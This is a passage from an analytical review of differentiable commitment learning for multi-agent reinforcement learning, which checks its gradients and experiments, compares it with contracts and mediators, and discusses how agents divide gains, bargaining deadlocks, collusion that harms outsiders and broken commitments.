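A vote is hard to differentiate because it is either yes or no. If an agent's probability of accepting rises from 0.60 to 0.61, its vote in a given round will usually stay the same, so the slope of the vote with respect to that probability is zero almost everywhere.

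DCL uses a standard technique, the *Gumbel-Softmax* distribution, to replace the vote by a number between 0 and 1 that does have a slope. It adds random noise g to the logarithm of each option's probability, divides by a *temperature* τ, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

y(accept) = exp[(log ψ(accept) + g₁)/τ] / (exp[(log ψ(accept) + g₁)/τ] + exp[(log ψ(refuse) + g₂)/τ])

Suppose an agent accepts with probability 0.6 and the noise drawn is 0.2 for accepting and 0.5 for refusing. The soft vote is 0.53 at a temperature of 1 and 0.74 at 0.1, and it approaches 1 as the temperature falls further. Lowering the temperature makes soft votes more like real ones but makes their slopes more erratic. Zhu and colleagues lowered the temperature from 10 to 1 during training in the Prisoner's Dilemma and kept it at 1 in the four-cell game. They treated proposals the same way, so that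 the slope captures how an agent's proposal affects its own return through another agent's vote.

This resembles opponent shaping, in which an agent anticipates how the other agent will learn, but a DCL agent anticipates only how the other will vote on the current proposal. DCL therefore doesn't need second derivatives of the other agent's objective, and it can work in a one-shot game.

To differentiate through the other agents' votes, an agent needs to know how they vote. In the centralised version of DCL, agents can access one another's policies and value networks during training, which is realistic if one developer trains them all. In the decentralised version, each agent estimates the others' policies and values and differentiates through those estimates.

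Zhu and colleagues call the second version fully decentralised, but their pseudocode suggests that agents still need a good deal of information about each other. Each agent fits its estimate of another agent's values to that agent's actual returns, so it has to see the other's rewards. It then trains its model of the other's policies with the DCL gradients, which assumes that the other agent is also learning by DCL. Competing firms might be as reluctant to reveal their agents' rewards to each other as to a mediator, and they could not count on a rival using the same learning method.

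### The penalty on harmful proposals

Even with these gradients, agents may fail to find the better equilibrium because they explore too little. DCL therefore includes an optional penalty, based on what Zhu and colleagues call incentive-compatible constraints. For every agent j, the proposals should on average be worth at least as much as independent play:

E[Qⱼ(s, m)] ≥ E[Qⱼ(s, a)]

When an agent updates its proposal policy, it adds the gradient of

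λ · Σⱼ min{0, E[Qⱼ(s, m)] − E[Qⱼ(s, a)]}

Each agent adds to the sum the amount by which it does worse under the proposals than without an agreement, or zero if it does no worse. The weight λ is 1 in the experiments with the penalty and 0 in those without it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, proposing cooperation instead of defection lowers the proposer's value under the joint proposal by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If both players fall short, the penalty therefore pushes each towards proposing cooperation with a slope of λ(2 − 1) = λ. If only the other player falls short, the slope is 2λ. If only the proposer falls short, the slope is −λ, so the penalty pushes the proposer away from proposing cooperation.

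Early in training, this push can determine the outcome. While both players vote at random, each has a slope of −0.25 from self-interest alone. With λ = 1, the penalty raises the slope to +0.75 if both players are falling short.

However, the penalty cannot rule out mutual defection. Two players who would defect without an agreement and also propose defection get −2 either way. Neither does worse under the agreement, so the penalty is zero. Zhu and colleagues note that agents can always satisfy the constraints by proposing what they would do independently. This means the constraints also allow proposals that achieve nothing.

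The pseudocode also compares each sampled proposal with sampled independent actions, whereas the formula compares averages. This makes the penalty stricter, because a one-sided plan can bring a penalty even if both agents benefit from such plans equally often.

One might object that the penalty builds concern for others into the agent, which changes its proposals to make other agents better off and so no longer maximises only its own expected return. This is in effect reward shaping, although it applies only to proposals and only while some agent would do worse under them than without an agreement.

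In their presentation of the work, Zhu and colleagues reply that the penalty does not apply to the commitment policy, so an agent can still vote against its own generous proposal if the proposal turns out to be unprofitable. They describe the penalty as a way to make an agent's proposals more likely to be accepted, which also benefits the agent.

This reply is convincing that the penalty is safe for the agent, but less convincing that a selfish agent would want it. An agent with well-trained votes can still refuse, so it will not bind itself to a plan that leaves it worse off than no agreement. But the penalty serves the agent's own interest only if the others vote well, because they would then refuse a plan that harms them anyway, and the agent loses nothing by not proposing it. If the others vote carelessly, the penalty makes the agent give up the profit it could make from their mistakes,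 so an owner who cared only about its own agent's return might prefer to switch the penalty off.

A better answer to the objection is to train agents without the penalty. Zhu and colleagues did this for both the centralised and decentralised versions of DCL. They report that the penalty made the agents converge faster, but that even without it both versions outperformed every baseline in all three of their main games. Cooperation in these games therefore did not depend on the penalty. However, they tested only two values of λ, in small games where agents can find the good plan by chance.

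### Does DCL count votes more than once?

The test without the penalty would show that self-interest is enough if the remaining gradients are purely self-interested. The published formulas leave some doubt about whether they are.

An agent's expected return is a sum over all possible patterns of votes, with each pattern's value weighted by its probability. Changing the agent's commitment policy changes these probabilities but not which patterns are unanimous, so the score term alone captures the policy's whole effect on the current step. In their proof, Zhu and colleagues also differentiate z, the indicator of unanimity, which produces the additional term with ∇cᵢ. For a fixed pattern of votes, z is constant and its derivative is zero. Once Gumbel-Softmax makes the votes soft, the derivative is no longer zero, and the additional term estimates the same effect that the score term already includes.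 Either term would be enough, so using both counts the effect roughly twice.

This probably does little harm to the commitment policy. Both terms point in the same direction on average, so the effect is similar to raising the learning rate.

Repeatedly counting the effect on votes matters more for proposals. A proposal affects the agent's return by changing both how likely a plan is to pass and what the plan is worth if it does, and the repeated counting gives too much weight to whether the plan passes.

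Suppose the other player always proposes cooperation, mutual cooperation passes with probability 0.6, and a plan in which only the agent defects passes with probability 0.4. If a plan fails, both players defect. Proposing cooperation then brings the agent an average gain of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, while proposing defection brings 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The slope of the agent's average gain with respect to its probability of proposing cooperation is therefore 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so a self-interested agent should move towards proposing defection.

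Counting the effect on votes a second time adds 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 to the slope, because proposing cooperation raises the chance of an agreement by 0.2 and an agreement is worth 1.5 on average to an agent that proposes each action half the time. The slope becomes +0.1, so the agent moves towards proposing cooperation instead. The proposal gradient may even count this effect three times, since the part with φᵢ already includes it and the parts with ψⱼ and ∇cⱼ each add it again. The slope would then be +0.4.

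This reading of the equations conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' claim that their gradients are unbiased. Their public code may handle these terms differently. If it follows the equations, DCL gives more weight than self-interest would to proposals that others will accept, even when λ is 0. The agents would still reach an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since neither could gain by changing its strategy, but we could not conclude that self-interested learning alone had brought them there.

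### Independent play while agreements hold

Another difficulty is that the action policy receives no gradient from the agent's returns while the agents keep agreeing, because of the factor 1 − z. The zero gradient is correct, since a policy that an agent never uses cannot affect its return. But the agent's votes depend on what it expects from independent play, and it may need to play independently when an agreement fails.

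Suppose two agents start to agree so early that each would still cooperate half the time without an agreement. If one of them then meets a partner that proposes defection and always defects, it refuses the proposal and gets −2.5 on average, whereas always defecting would have given it −2.

The value network has a similar problem, because it learns only from joint actions the agents have taken. Suppose independent play is worth 1 to an agent that has barely practised it, but would be worth 3 after more training. The agent will accept a plan worth 2, and the longer it keeps accepting, the less it learns about independent play.

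In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents get plenty of early practice at playing without an agreement, because two random voters reject three-quarters of all plans and ten reject all but about one in a thousand. Defection is also easy to learn. The difficulty is more likely to arise in games where good independent play takes skill, or when an agent changes partners after training. Making the agents ignore an agreement in a small share of training steps would keep both networks up to date.

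### Two tests of DCL

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Zhu and colleagues trained each method for 10,000 iterations of 128 samples and averaged the results over ten random seeds. DCL agents converged to mutual cooperation, with a social welfare of −2, the highest the game allows. The decentralised version also reached mutual cooperation but oscillated more beforehand, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to inaccurate early estimates of the other agent's policies.

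The learned policies matched the equilibrium strategy. The probabilities of proposing mutual cooperation and of accepting it both rose to 1, while the probability of cooperating without an agreement fell to 0. The agents also learned to accept a plan in which only the other player cooperates and to refuse one in which they would cooperate alone.

From this, Zhu and colleagues conclude that DCL agents are robust to "malicious" partners. If a partner always proposes defection, the agent refuses and then defects, so it gets −2 and cannot be exploited. This conclusion follows from the learned policies, but Zhu and colleagues do not report a separate experiment with such a partner. Such a partner is also an easy case, because an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can always secure −2 by defecting, and the agent often met the one-sided plan it has to refuse early in training. A harder test would use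 a partner that changes its behaviour over time, or a game in which no single action is safe.

The four-cell game adds states and steps. Each step from the starting positions is a Prisoner's Dilemma with 1 added to every payoff, where advancing is defection. But positions carry over, so one advance affects later rewards until the agent moves back. If both agents advance whenever they can, each loses more than 40 over the sixteen steps, before discounting.

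DCL agents gradually learned to stay near their own ends and reached a return of zero, the best they can do together. None of the baselines converged to cooperation. This shows that DCL can learn agreements when rewards depend on earlier moves, but not that it can find complicated plans, since the game has only sixteen states and the same simple agreement works in the starting state at every step.

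In both games, the good plan also consists of definite actions, which are all that a DCL agent can propose. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this restriction as a limitation and suggest extending the method to random plans. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which a player that commits first raises its payoff from 2 to 3.5 by committing to a random mixture of actions, but gains nothing if it can commit only to a definite one.

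### Why contracts failed here and worked elsewhere

Zhu and colleagues compared DCL with independent PPO, learned mediators, and MOCA, the method for learning formal contracts. They report learning curves instead of final scores, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

Independent PPO ended in mutual defection, as expected. MOCA did too after a few iterations. This is more surprising because *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), the conference version of their work on formal contracts, reports that contracts led to the best possible joint outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma with two, four and eight agents. Its two-agent game is the one Zhu and colleagues used, with 3 added to every payoff. In the paper's tests, even a standard learning algorithm without MOCA's two phases solved it.

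The most likely reason is the set of contracts, which Christoffersen and colleagues designed by hand. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the set contained only contracts under which a defector paid between 0 and 2. Half of these payments are above 1, which is enough to make cooperation dominant. Zhu and colleagues attribute MOCA's failure to the lack of "a specific choice of contract space and hand-crafted rules". They describe the contract only as a learnable payment that changes the agents' rewards.

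Suppose a contract instead specifies a separate payment for each of the four outcomes, and we draw each payment at random between −2 and 2. Cooperation is dominant for both players only if a lone defector, whichever player it is, must pay at least 1 more than it would after either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. By a rough calculation, only about one random contract in 192 meets this condition, compared with one in two from the hand-designed set. If payments did not depend on actions at all, no contract would make cooperation dominant.

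The speed of the failure also suggests a problem with the contracts. With the original set, half of the contracts that MOCA draws in its first phase would lead agents to cooperate if they had learned to respond to contracts, so social welfare would average about −3. A quick fall to −4 suggests that the contracts did not reward cooperation or that the agents never learned to respond to them. The fall could also result from how the curve was drawn, because rewards in MOCA's first phase are hard to compare with those of other methods. Christoffersen and colleagues left MOCA out of their own learning curves for this reason.

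The training settings differed too:

| Setting in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Christoffersen and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Payment for defecting, from 0 to 2 with two agents | Learnable payment, form not specified |
| Units in each hidden layer | 64 | 8 |
| Samples per training batch | 12,000 in most training | 128 |
| Updates per iteration | 30 | 1 |
| Learning rate of the policies | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
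| Samples in total | About 1 million | About 1.3 million |

The total amount of data is similar, but each update in the comparison used far fewer samples. Christoffersen and colleagues found that batches of only 128 or 256 samples degraded performance "very significantly" in most of their training, although 128 was enough when agents were learning to play under a given contract. Small batches may therefore have made it harder for MOCA's agents to learn which contracts to propose and accept.

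Zhu and colleagues used the MOCA developers' released code and gave all the methods the same network size, batch size and learning rates. These shared settings may suit some methods better than others. Their tables list a bonus for keeping policies random early in training for DCL and mediated learning, but not for MOCA or independent PPO. Such a bonus might help agents keep proposing cooperation until their votes become selective. Christoffersen and colleagues used no such bonus either, so its absence does not explain why MOCA succeeded in one set of tests and failed in the other.

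Binding actions does have a practical advantage over using contracts. A designer who uses contracts has to choose what the payments depend on, whereas a Markov commitment game takes its proposals directly from the game's actions. The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore has just four joint proposals, one of which is mutual cooperation. The advantage shrinks with more agents and actions, because the number of joint proposals grows exponentially with the number of agents.

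These tests don't show that payments work worse than binding actions in general. The games in the comparison are symmetric, so a plan without payments can benefit everyone. Christoffersen and colleagues also tested Emergency Merge, where they point out that reaching the highest social welfare without payments makes at least one agent worse off. Nobody appears to have tested DCL there or in Cleanup. Learned payments have also succeeded with a different design. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a separate learner, the principal, offered payments to two agents in the Coin Game. The agents matched the best possible joint performance while the principal paid out just over 30% of social welfare. Paying a constant proportion was much less effective for the same budget.

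### Mediators and the missing baselines

The mediator without constraints came second to DCL in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This roughly agrees with the results of Ivanov and colleagues, whose naive mediator almost always achieved cooperation in that game. The constrained mediator settled on neither cooperation nor defection, even though the constraints helped in the larger games in their own experiments.

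Zhu and colleagues suggest two causes. Agents in mediated learning treat the others as part of the environment, so the value estimates used in the constraints may be inaccurate. The weights on the constraints also change during training, so the mediator's objective keeps shifting. Both explanations are plausible, but poor tuning is also a plausible cause, since the weights must adapt at a suitable speed. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a poor test of the constraints, because the mediator does not need them in that game.

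The independent PPO agents played the original game, while the DCL agents played a game with proposals and votes, so the comparison combines the effect of changing the game with the effect of the learning method. A more informative baseline, which is missing, would train ordinary independent learners in the Markov commitment game, letting them propose and vote without differentiating through anyone else's votes. If they also learned to cooperate, the voting rule would deserve most of the credit. Christoffersen and colleagues ran the corresponding test for contracts, and ordinary learners did well in the simple games but fell behind MOCA in the harder ones. The protocol of Hughes and colleagues, in which agents bind themselves by making matching offers, would have been another close comparison.

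No independent replication of the DCL experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026. Some later work lets agents write the agreements themselves. Tewolde and colleagues ask each language-model agent to design and propose a mediator or a contract, because theory usually doesn't specify where these come from. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) is also about contracts that agents negotiate themselves. If agents can write good agreements, a designer no longer has to choose the contract space by hand. That choice is probably why MOCA failed in the comparison with DCL.

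## Who gains from an agreement, and when bargaining stalls

Agents that find a good agreement still have to divide the gain from it, which is 2 units in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Credible commitments make this gain available, but each agent's share depends on who may propose, what a proposal may contain, and what each agent gets if nobody agrees.

### Dividing the gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Under the theorem on formal contracts, the proposer keeps nearly all of the gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the row player can propose a contract under which both cooperate, a defector pays a large fine, and the column player pays a fee of almost 1 for signing. The column player accepts because it still gets slightly more than the −2 it would get after a veto, and the row player ends up close to 0. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that only the proposer benefits. They think this doesn't matter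 for a fleet of robots that has to coordinate on locations, but call it "clearly unfair" in other settings.

The table compares this split with what the two players get under other arrangements. Where terms are negotiable, it uses the best terms for the row player that the column player would accept.

| Arrangement | Row player | Column player | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | −2 | −2 | −4 |
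| Binding agreement on definite actions | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Binding agreement on a lottery over actions | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |
| Mediator that maximises social welfare | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Formal contract | 0 | −2 | −2 |

An agreement on definite actions divides the gain equally only because the players have just four plans to choose from, and mutual cooperation is the only one both prefer to no agreement. If they could bind themselves to a coin toss between mutual cooperation and the column player cooperating alone, the row player could hold out for the coin toss and keep the whole gain. Zhu and colleagues suggest allowing random plans, which would let agents reach more kinds of agreement but also give them more to bargain over.

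A mediator that maximises the sum of rewards can also produce an unequal split, because it gives each player only enough to keep that player from leaving, much as a selfish proposer would. In the game that Ivanov and colleagues built around a sacrifice, the best lottery raises the first player's payoff by 2.5 and leaves the second player's unchanged.

The experiments with formal contracts do not show how learners would divide the gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the only payments available there were fines for defecting. If agents could also charge a fee for signing, they might not reach the theorem's extreme split. A fee of 0.5 leaves the other player a gain of 0.5 from accepting, while a fee of 0.99 leaves it 0.01, which the noise in training could easily hide. A proposer that learns from experience may therefore find that it earns more with moderate fees.

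Different rules can also make the split more even. If a coin toss decides who proposes, both players expect −1 beforehand, though one of them will still do badly. Letting the other player make a counteroffer works better, as in Rubinstein's (1982) model of alternating offers. Suppose each round of delay shrinks the gain by a factor δ, and let *x* be the share that a proposer can keep. A player who refuses becomes the proposer one round later and can expect δx, so the current proposer has to offer that much:

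x = 1 − δx, and therefore x = 1/(1 + δ)

With δ = 0.9, the proposer keeps about 53% of the gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer gets about −0.95 and the other player about −1.05.

All of these calculations depend on what the players would get without an agreement. If the column player expected −3 after a veto instead of −2, the row player could charge it a fee of 2 instead of 1. A proposer can therefore gain by making refusal worse for the other player. The right to refuse is little protection against this, because the other player will consent to anything better than the threatened outcome. Differentiable commitment learning (DCL) gives agents little reason to develop such threats, since they cannot punish a particular refusal.

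### A free rider that the others accept

With more agents, even an agreement on definite actions can be very unequal. Zhu and colleagues tested DCL, with its penalty on harmful proposals, in a public goods game with 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents and a benefit factor β of 1.5. They report that the agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals in every group, and that most agents learned to propose contributing.

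To interpret the results, we need to know the reward. The paper prints it as

Rᵢ = β Σⱼ Cⱼ − Cᵢ

where Cᵢ is what agent i contributes. With β = 1.5, an agent would get back 1.5 for every unit it put in, so contributing would be dominant. Yet Zhu and colleagues write that free riding is dominant, and they restrict β to values between 1 and the number of agents N. Both statements make sense if the agents share the pool equally:

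Rᵢ = (β/N) Σⱼ Cⱼ − Cᵢ

Christoffersen and colleagues use this second form, with a factor of 1.2, in their public goods game. The reported welfare also fits this form. If each contributor gives one unit, it becomes 1.5 in the pool, so each adds 0.5 to social welfare. The last three columns below follow from this assumption.

| Agents | Proposals accepted | Social welfare | Welfare if all contribute | Contributors implied | Fewest contributors who all gain |
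|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5 | 7.3 | 7 |

In the two smaller groups, nearly all agents contribute. Welfare is about 80% of the maximum with five agents and about 73% with ten.

Self-interest would explain this pattern. If *k* of the N agents contribute, each contributor gets 1.5k/N − 1, which is positive only if more than two thirds of the group contribute. When all five agents contribute, each gets 0.5. If one of them proposes to contribute nothing, it gets 1.2 and the other four get 0.2 each, which is still more than the 0 they would get by refusing, so they accept. A second free rider would leave the three remaining contributors with −0.1 each, and they would refuse. In smaller groups, even one free rider is too many, because the lone contributor in a group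 of two would lose by agreeing and the two contributors in a group of three would gain nothing.

The five agents therefore seem to have settled on a plan with one free rider. Such a plan has a social welfare of 2, and multiplying this by the acceptance rate gives 1.992, very close to the reported 1.989. For three agents who all contribute, the same calculation gives exactly the reported 1.491. With ten agents, the average lies between the welfare of seven contributors and that of eight, so different runs may have settled on different numbers of contributors.

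This is an inference from averages over five random seeds. Five agents that each contributed 0.8 units would produce almost the same total, if the game allows fractions. The code released by Zhu and colleagues should show whether it does, and whether the reward is really divided by N.

If the inference is right, the gains are very unequal. In a group of ten with seven contributors, each contributor gains 0.05 and each free rider gains 1.05. The penalty on harmful proposals does not prevent this, because the agreement leaves nobody worse off.

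Zhu and colleagues conclude that DCL scales well to many players. The high acceptance rate is weak support for this, since agents also accept plans that waste a large part of the possible gain. Training time rose from 4 hours with two agents to 32 hours with ten. The researchers report no results for other methods in this game, so we can't tell whether a mediator or a contract would have done better.

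### Conditions set in advance

The contributors are in a weak position because they vote after the free rider has made its proposal. By then, each of them loses 0.2 by refusing. If each of the four had committed beforehand to contribute only if all five did, the fifth agent would have contributed, because it would have received 0.5 by contributing and 0 otherwise.

*Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig) studies a mechanism in which all players simultaneously choose binding functions that set how much they will contribute for any contributions by the others. Heitzig proves that, in a large class of public goods games, the outcomes of the mechanism's *strong Nash equilibria* are exactly the *core* of the underlying game. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. The core consists of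 the outcomes that no group could improve on for all its members by acting on its own. Heitzig also shows that players can reach these outcomes through simple individual learning.

Similarly, Oechssler's *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* shows that players who keep switching to better replies that others cannot exploit converge to Pareto-optimal contributions if they play the game repeatedly. Neither result requires an authority to enforce an agreement between several parties, though something must still enforce each player's own commitment.

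But these guarantees do not settle how the gains are divided either. In the five-agent game, full contribution and the plan with one free rider both belong to the core if the agents cannot pay one another and a group acting alone can expect nothing from outsiders. The free-rider plan belongs because the four contributors could get no more than 0.2 each by themselves, and any change that helped them would hurt the free rider. An agent that commits to contributing nothing may therefore still pressure the others into contributing without it. If two agents do this at once, the other three would lose by contributing, so nobody gets anything.

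### Taking turns

Agents can also divide a gain over time by taking turns. In a repeated game from Zhu and colleagues, a lone taker gets 2, the player who gives way gets −1, and both get 0 if they do the same thing. The DCL agents that learned to alternate in this game earned far more than agents trained with the other methods. With perfect alternation, each player averages 0.5 per step, for a total of 8 over the experiment's sixteen steps, before discounting.

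Zhu and colleagues call this game purely conflicting because one player's gain always comes with a loss for the other. But the gain is larger than the loss, and the players share the difference by taking turns. If the two payoffs always added up to zero, no plan, however long, could benefit both. In their presentation of the work, they accordingly claim only that commitments over several steps help in "some" repeated competitive games.

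The players still have to decide who gives way first. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiment, the order hardly matters. Over sixteen steps, the player who takes first gets a discounted return of about 7.54 and the other gets about 7.32. With a factor of 0.6, the first taker would get 1.4 from each pair of steps and the other only 0.2. The player who gives way first also risks the game ending before the other returns the favour.

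Each player prefers to take first, but if each proposes to do so, neither gains anything. Learners that experiment at random will probably break this tie eventually. In Zhu and colleagues' example of the learned sequence, the first agent gives way first. They plot each agent's return separately but average it over ten runs, which can hide differences between runs in who took first.

Longer plans leave more room for disagreement. A two-step plan that benefits both players has to let each take once. A sixteen-step plan could let the row player take anywhere from six to ten times and the column player take in the remaining steps. If the row player takes ten times, it gets 14 and the column player gets 2, before discounting. Both prefer this to 0, and the total is 16 however they divide the turns. Longer plans can therefore make an agreement possible but also give the players more reason to hold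 out for better terms.

### Commitment to incompatible demands

A player that can bind itself before the bargaining ends may try to gain by credibly refusing to accept less than nearly everything. The other player can then only take what is left or get nothing. Schelling saw bargaining largely as a struggle to make such commitments first. But both players may commit this way, and then they cannot reach an agreement.

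Crawford (1982) formalized this idea in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*. Two bargainers choose at the same time whether to try to commit to a demand. Each then privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. If both have made large demands and both would lose too much by backing down, they reach an impasse, even though both are rational and would have preferred some other agreement. Neither could know in advance that the other would be unable to back down.

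Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, found that conflict can be hard to avoid even without this private information. A simplified version of their model shows why. Two players divide 1 unit. Each can wait or pay a small cost to try to bind itself to demanding the whole unit, and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. If only one player is bound, it gets everything. If neither is, they split the unit equally, and if both are, they get nothing. Leaving out the small cost, the expected payoffs are:

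| | Other waits | Other tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| **Try to commit** | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.18, 0.18 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, as long as the payoff deducted for trying is less than 0.08. Yet both would be better off if neither tried. When both try, there is a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 probability that both attempts succeed and the players end in conflict.

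In this model, a player that commits to a modest demand for half gets the same share as it would by waiting, but also incurs the cost of committing. Players therefore make no modest commitments, and since committing to everything is better than waiting, they make only the extreme demands. Ellingsen and Miettinen show more generally that if attempts to commit succeed with probability *q* below 1, conflict occurs with probability q².

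When attempts to commit always succeed, a player who expects the other to commit to demanding everything gets nothing whether or not it commits too. Since committing reduces its payoff, it does better to wait. In two of the possible outcomes, one player therefore commits, the other waits, and the first gets everything. In a third, both choose at random whether to commit, and conflict is very likely. If committing reduces a player's payoff by 0.05, each player in the simplified version commits nine times in ten, which leads to conflict 81% of the time. More reliable commitment devices do not by themselves make bargaining safer, because players can use them to commit to demands as well as agreements.

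### What a vote can prevent

A rule that requires consent prevents the formal negotiation from locking agents into incompatible demands. If two agents in a Markov commitment game make incompatible proposals, the vote fails and neither is bound by its own. They lose some time but can try again at the next step. A contract that takes effect only when everyone signs it has the same advantage.

However, the rule cannot stop an owner from committing its agent outside the negotiation. Suppose that, in the repeated conflict game, an owner trains an agent to refuse every plan that requires it to give way first, and then stops training it. The fixed policy now serves as the commitment device. A partner that is still learning gets 0 per step by holding out and close to 0.5 by giving way first, so it learns to give way. If the partner's owner has done the same, the two agents refuse each other's plans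 forever and both get 0.

Further training would help break the deadlock, because an agent that keeps refusing good plans would get a lower return. But each owner would rather the other side's agent adjusted. An owner might therefore stop training early, or claim to have done so, to get better terms. This resembles the race to commit in Schelling's account, and the voting rule does not prevent it.

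### Different ideas of fairness

Agents can also become stubborn without anybody intending it. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) point out that most games used to study cooperation between learning agents have a single cooperative outcome that everybody can agree on. Many real situations have several Pareto-optimal outcomes, which the agents rank differently. Two agents may then both try to cooperate and still fail because they have learned different norms for what cooperation requires.

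Suppose two firms' agents have to choose a joint project. Project A is worth 4 to the first and 1 to the second, while project B is worth 2 to each. If they choose different projects, both get nothing. An agent that learned to maximise the total payoff expects both to choose A, and one that learned to favour the worse-off party expects both to choose B. Each does well with a partner that learned the same norm, but if these two agents are paired, they choose different projects and get nothing. If each also mistakes the other's choice for defection and punishes it, the conflict may last for the rest of the game.

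Stastny and colleagues showed experimentally that common methods for producing cooperation fail in this way. They then developed *norm-adaptive* agents, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. In the example, an agent that prefers A but also accepts B can switch when it sees its partner following the other norm. Norm-adaptive agents cooperated significantly more.

Adaptability can make an agent easier to exploit, though. If an agent will accept any norm, others have an incentive to insist on the one that suits them best. An agent that accepts only a few norms is harder to exploit, but it will fail to cooperate with partners who accept none of them. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off as fundamental, which would mean that better training could not remove it.

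Voting on plans would help with part of the problem, because in the choice of projects a self-interested agent would accept either A or B over 0. But in a Markov commitment game each agent proposes only its own action, so if one keeps proposing A and the other B, they never get a useful plan to vote on. The experiments with DCL do not test this, because the reported results come from agents that could settle on a convention while training together. A better test would train pairs separately, then swap partners and see whether they still agree. In the repeated conflict game, two agents that both learned to take first might fail together, even if neither ever failed with its old partner.

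### Learning to bargain over teams

Agents that train together can learn to divide gains without anyone writing the terms. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained self-interested agents to form teams through binding agreements and to share the reward. The method does not depend on a particular negotiation protocol, and agents learn from experience alone. The trained agents did better than hand-written bots, and their outcomes were consistent with fair divisions predicted by cooperative game theory.

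Fairness here is usually measured by the *Shapley value*, which gives each agent the average amount it adds when the agents join the team one by one, taken over all possible orders. These shares can be unequal. Suppose a team earns 1 if its members have at least 4 units of some resource between them, and three agents have 3, 1 and 1 units. The large agent brings the team to at least 4 units unless it joins first, so its Shapley value is 2/3. When it joins first, the next agent brings the team to 4, so each small agent's value is 1/6.

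For the same three agents, the core is harsher on the two small ones, leaving them with nothing. If one small agent received anything, the large agent and the other small agent could leave it out and share that amount. The two small agents can undercut each other until the large one gets everything. The division that learners reach in such a game may therefore depend on how many offers they can make before time runs out.

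Bachrach and colleagues also placed the agents in a spatial environment and found that their physical location affected the outcome of negotiation. This fits how the no-agreement outcome affects bargaining elsewhere, since an agent with better alternatives nearby has less to lose by refusing. Their results suggest that learners can reach a deal when there are many ways to split the reward, but are less informative about agents that have not met before, whose owners may have trained them to expect different shares.

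### Agreements that harm outsiders

Team negotiations can leave someone with nothing if the rules don't require that person's consent. In the alliance games of Hughes and colleagues, two players gain at the expense of a third who has no vote. In a Markov commitment game, the third player would also vote, and it would refuse because it gets 1/3 without the alliance and nothing with it. But many people affected by an agreement are not players in the game, so requiring every player's consent would not protect them.

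Suppose two firms' agents set prices for a product that costs 6 to make. Sixty customers would pay up to 10 for it, and another forty would pay up to 8. Competition drives the price down to 6, at which the firms make no profit. If the agents can bind themselves to charge 10, they sell to sixty customers and make 240 in profit. The customers lose 320, of which 240 goes to the firms and 80 is lost because forty of them no longer buy. Both agents consent and gain, so a researcher who counted only their returns would conclude that social welfare had increased.

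The firms still face a social dilemma, since each would gain by undercutting the other. A method that helps agents escape such dilemmas will also help the firms avoid undercutting each other, whether it binds actions or payments. Dafoe and colleagues list possible downsides of more cooperative AI, including collusion and harm to those excluded from cooperation.

Giving the customers a vote would stop the agreement even if the parties could pay one another, because the firms' gain of 240 could not cover the customers' loss of 320. When everyone affected can vote and payments are possible, only agreements that raise the group's total can benefit everybody. However, any one of the hundred customers could then block a useful agreement or demand a large payment for accepting it.

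A developer is more likely to rule out certain agreements than to give every affected person a vote. Competition law, for example, bans price-fixing between rivals. Someone then has to check what the agents agree to, which is easier when they make explicit proposals than when they have learned to keep prices high without announcing anything.

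## What happens when commitments can be broken

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on Markov commitment games, agents cannot break their commitments because the environment carries out every plan that all the agents have accepted. Outside a simulation, something else would have to enforce the plans, and it would sometimes fail.

A commitment device that sometimes fails can still be worth having. Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree to cooperate, the device holds each of them to the plan with probability *h*, and a player who escapes defects. Each player's expected payoff is then −2 + *h*, which is better than the −2 from mutual defection for any *h* above zero. Agreeing is riskier for a player whom the device binds more reliably than it binds the partner. If a player can never escape but the partner is bound only with probability *h*, the first player's expected payoff is −3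 + 2*h*, so that player should agree only if *h* is above one half.

Agents trained by differentiable commitment learning (DCL) might not detect a partner that breaks its commitments. They refuse plans in which the partner defects, but a partner could propose cooperation, accept the plan, and defect anyway. The published gradients value an accepted plan at Qᵢ(s, m), the return if everybody carries it out. That estimate would stay at −1 while the agent actually received −3, so training would give the agent no incentive to stop accepting. To stop, it would have to learn what happens after it agrees to a plan with this particular partner.

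### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles et al., 2022) studies broken agreements on a much larger scale. In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, each trying to own most of the supply centres. Units can support another player's units, so players need allies. They negotiate before each turn and then all move at once, and the rules don't oblige anyone to keep a promise.

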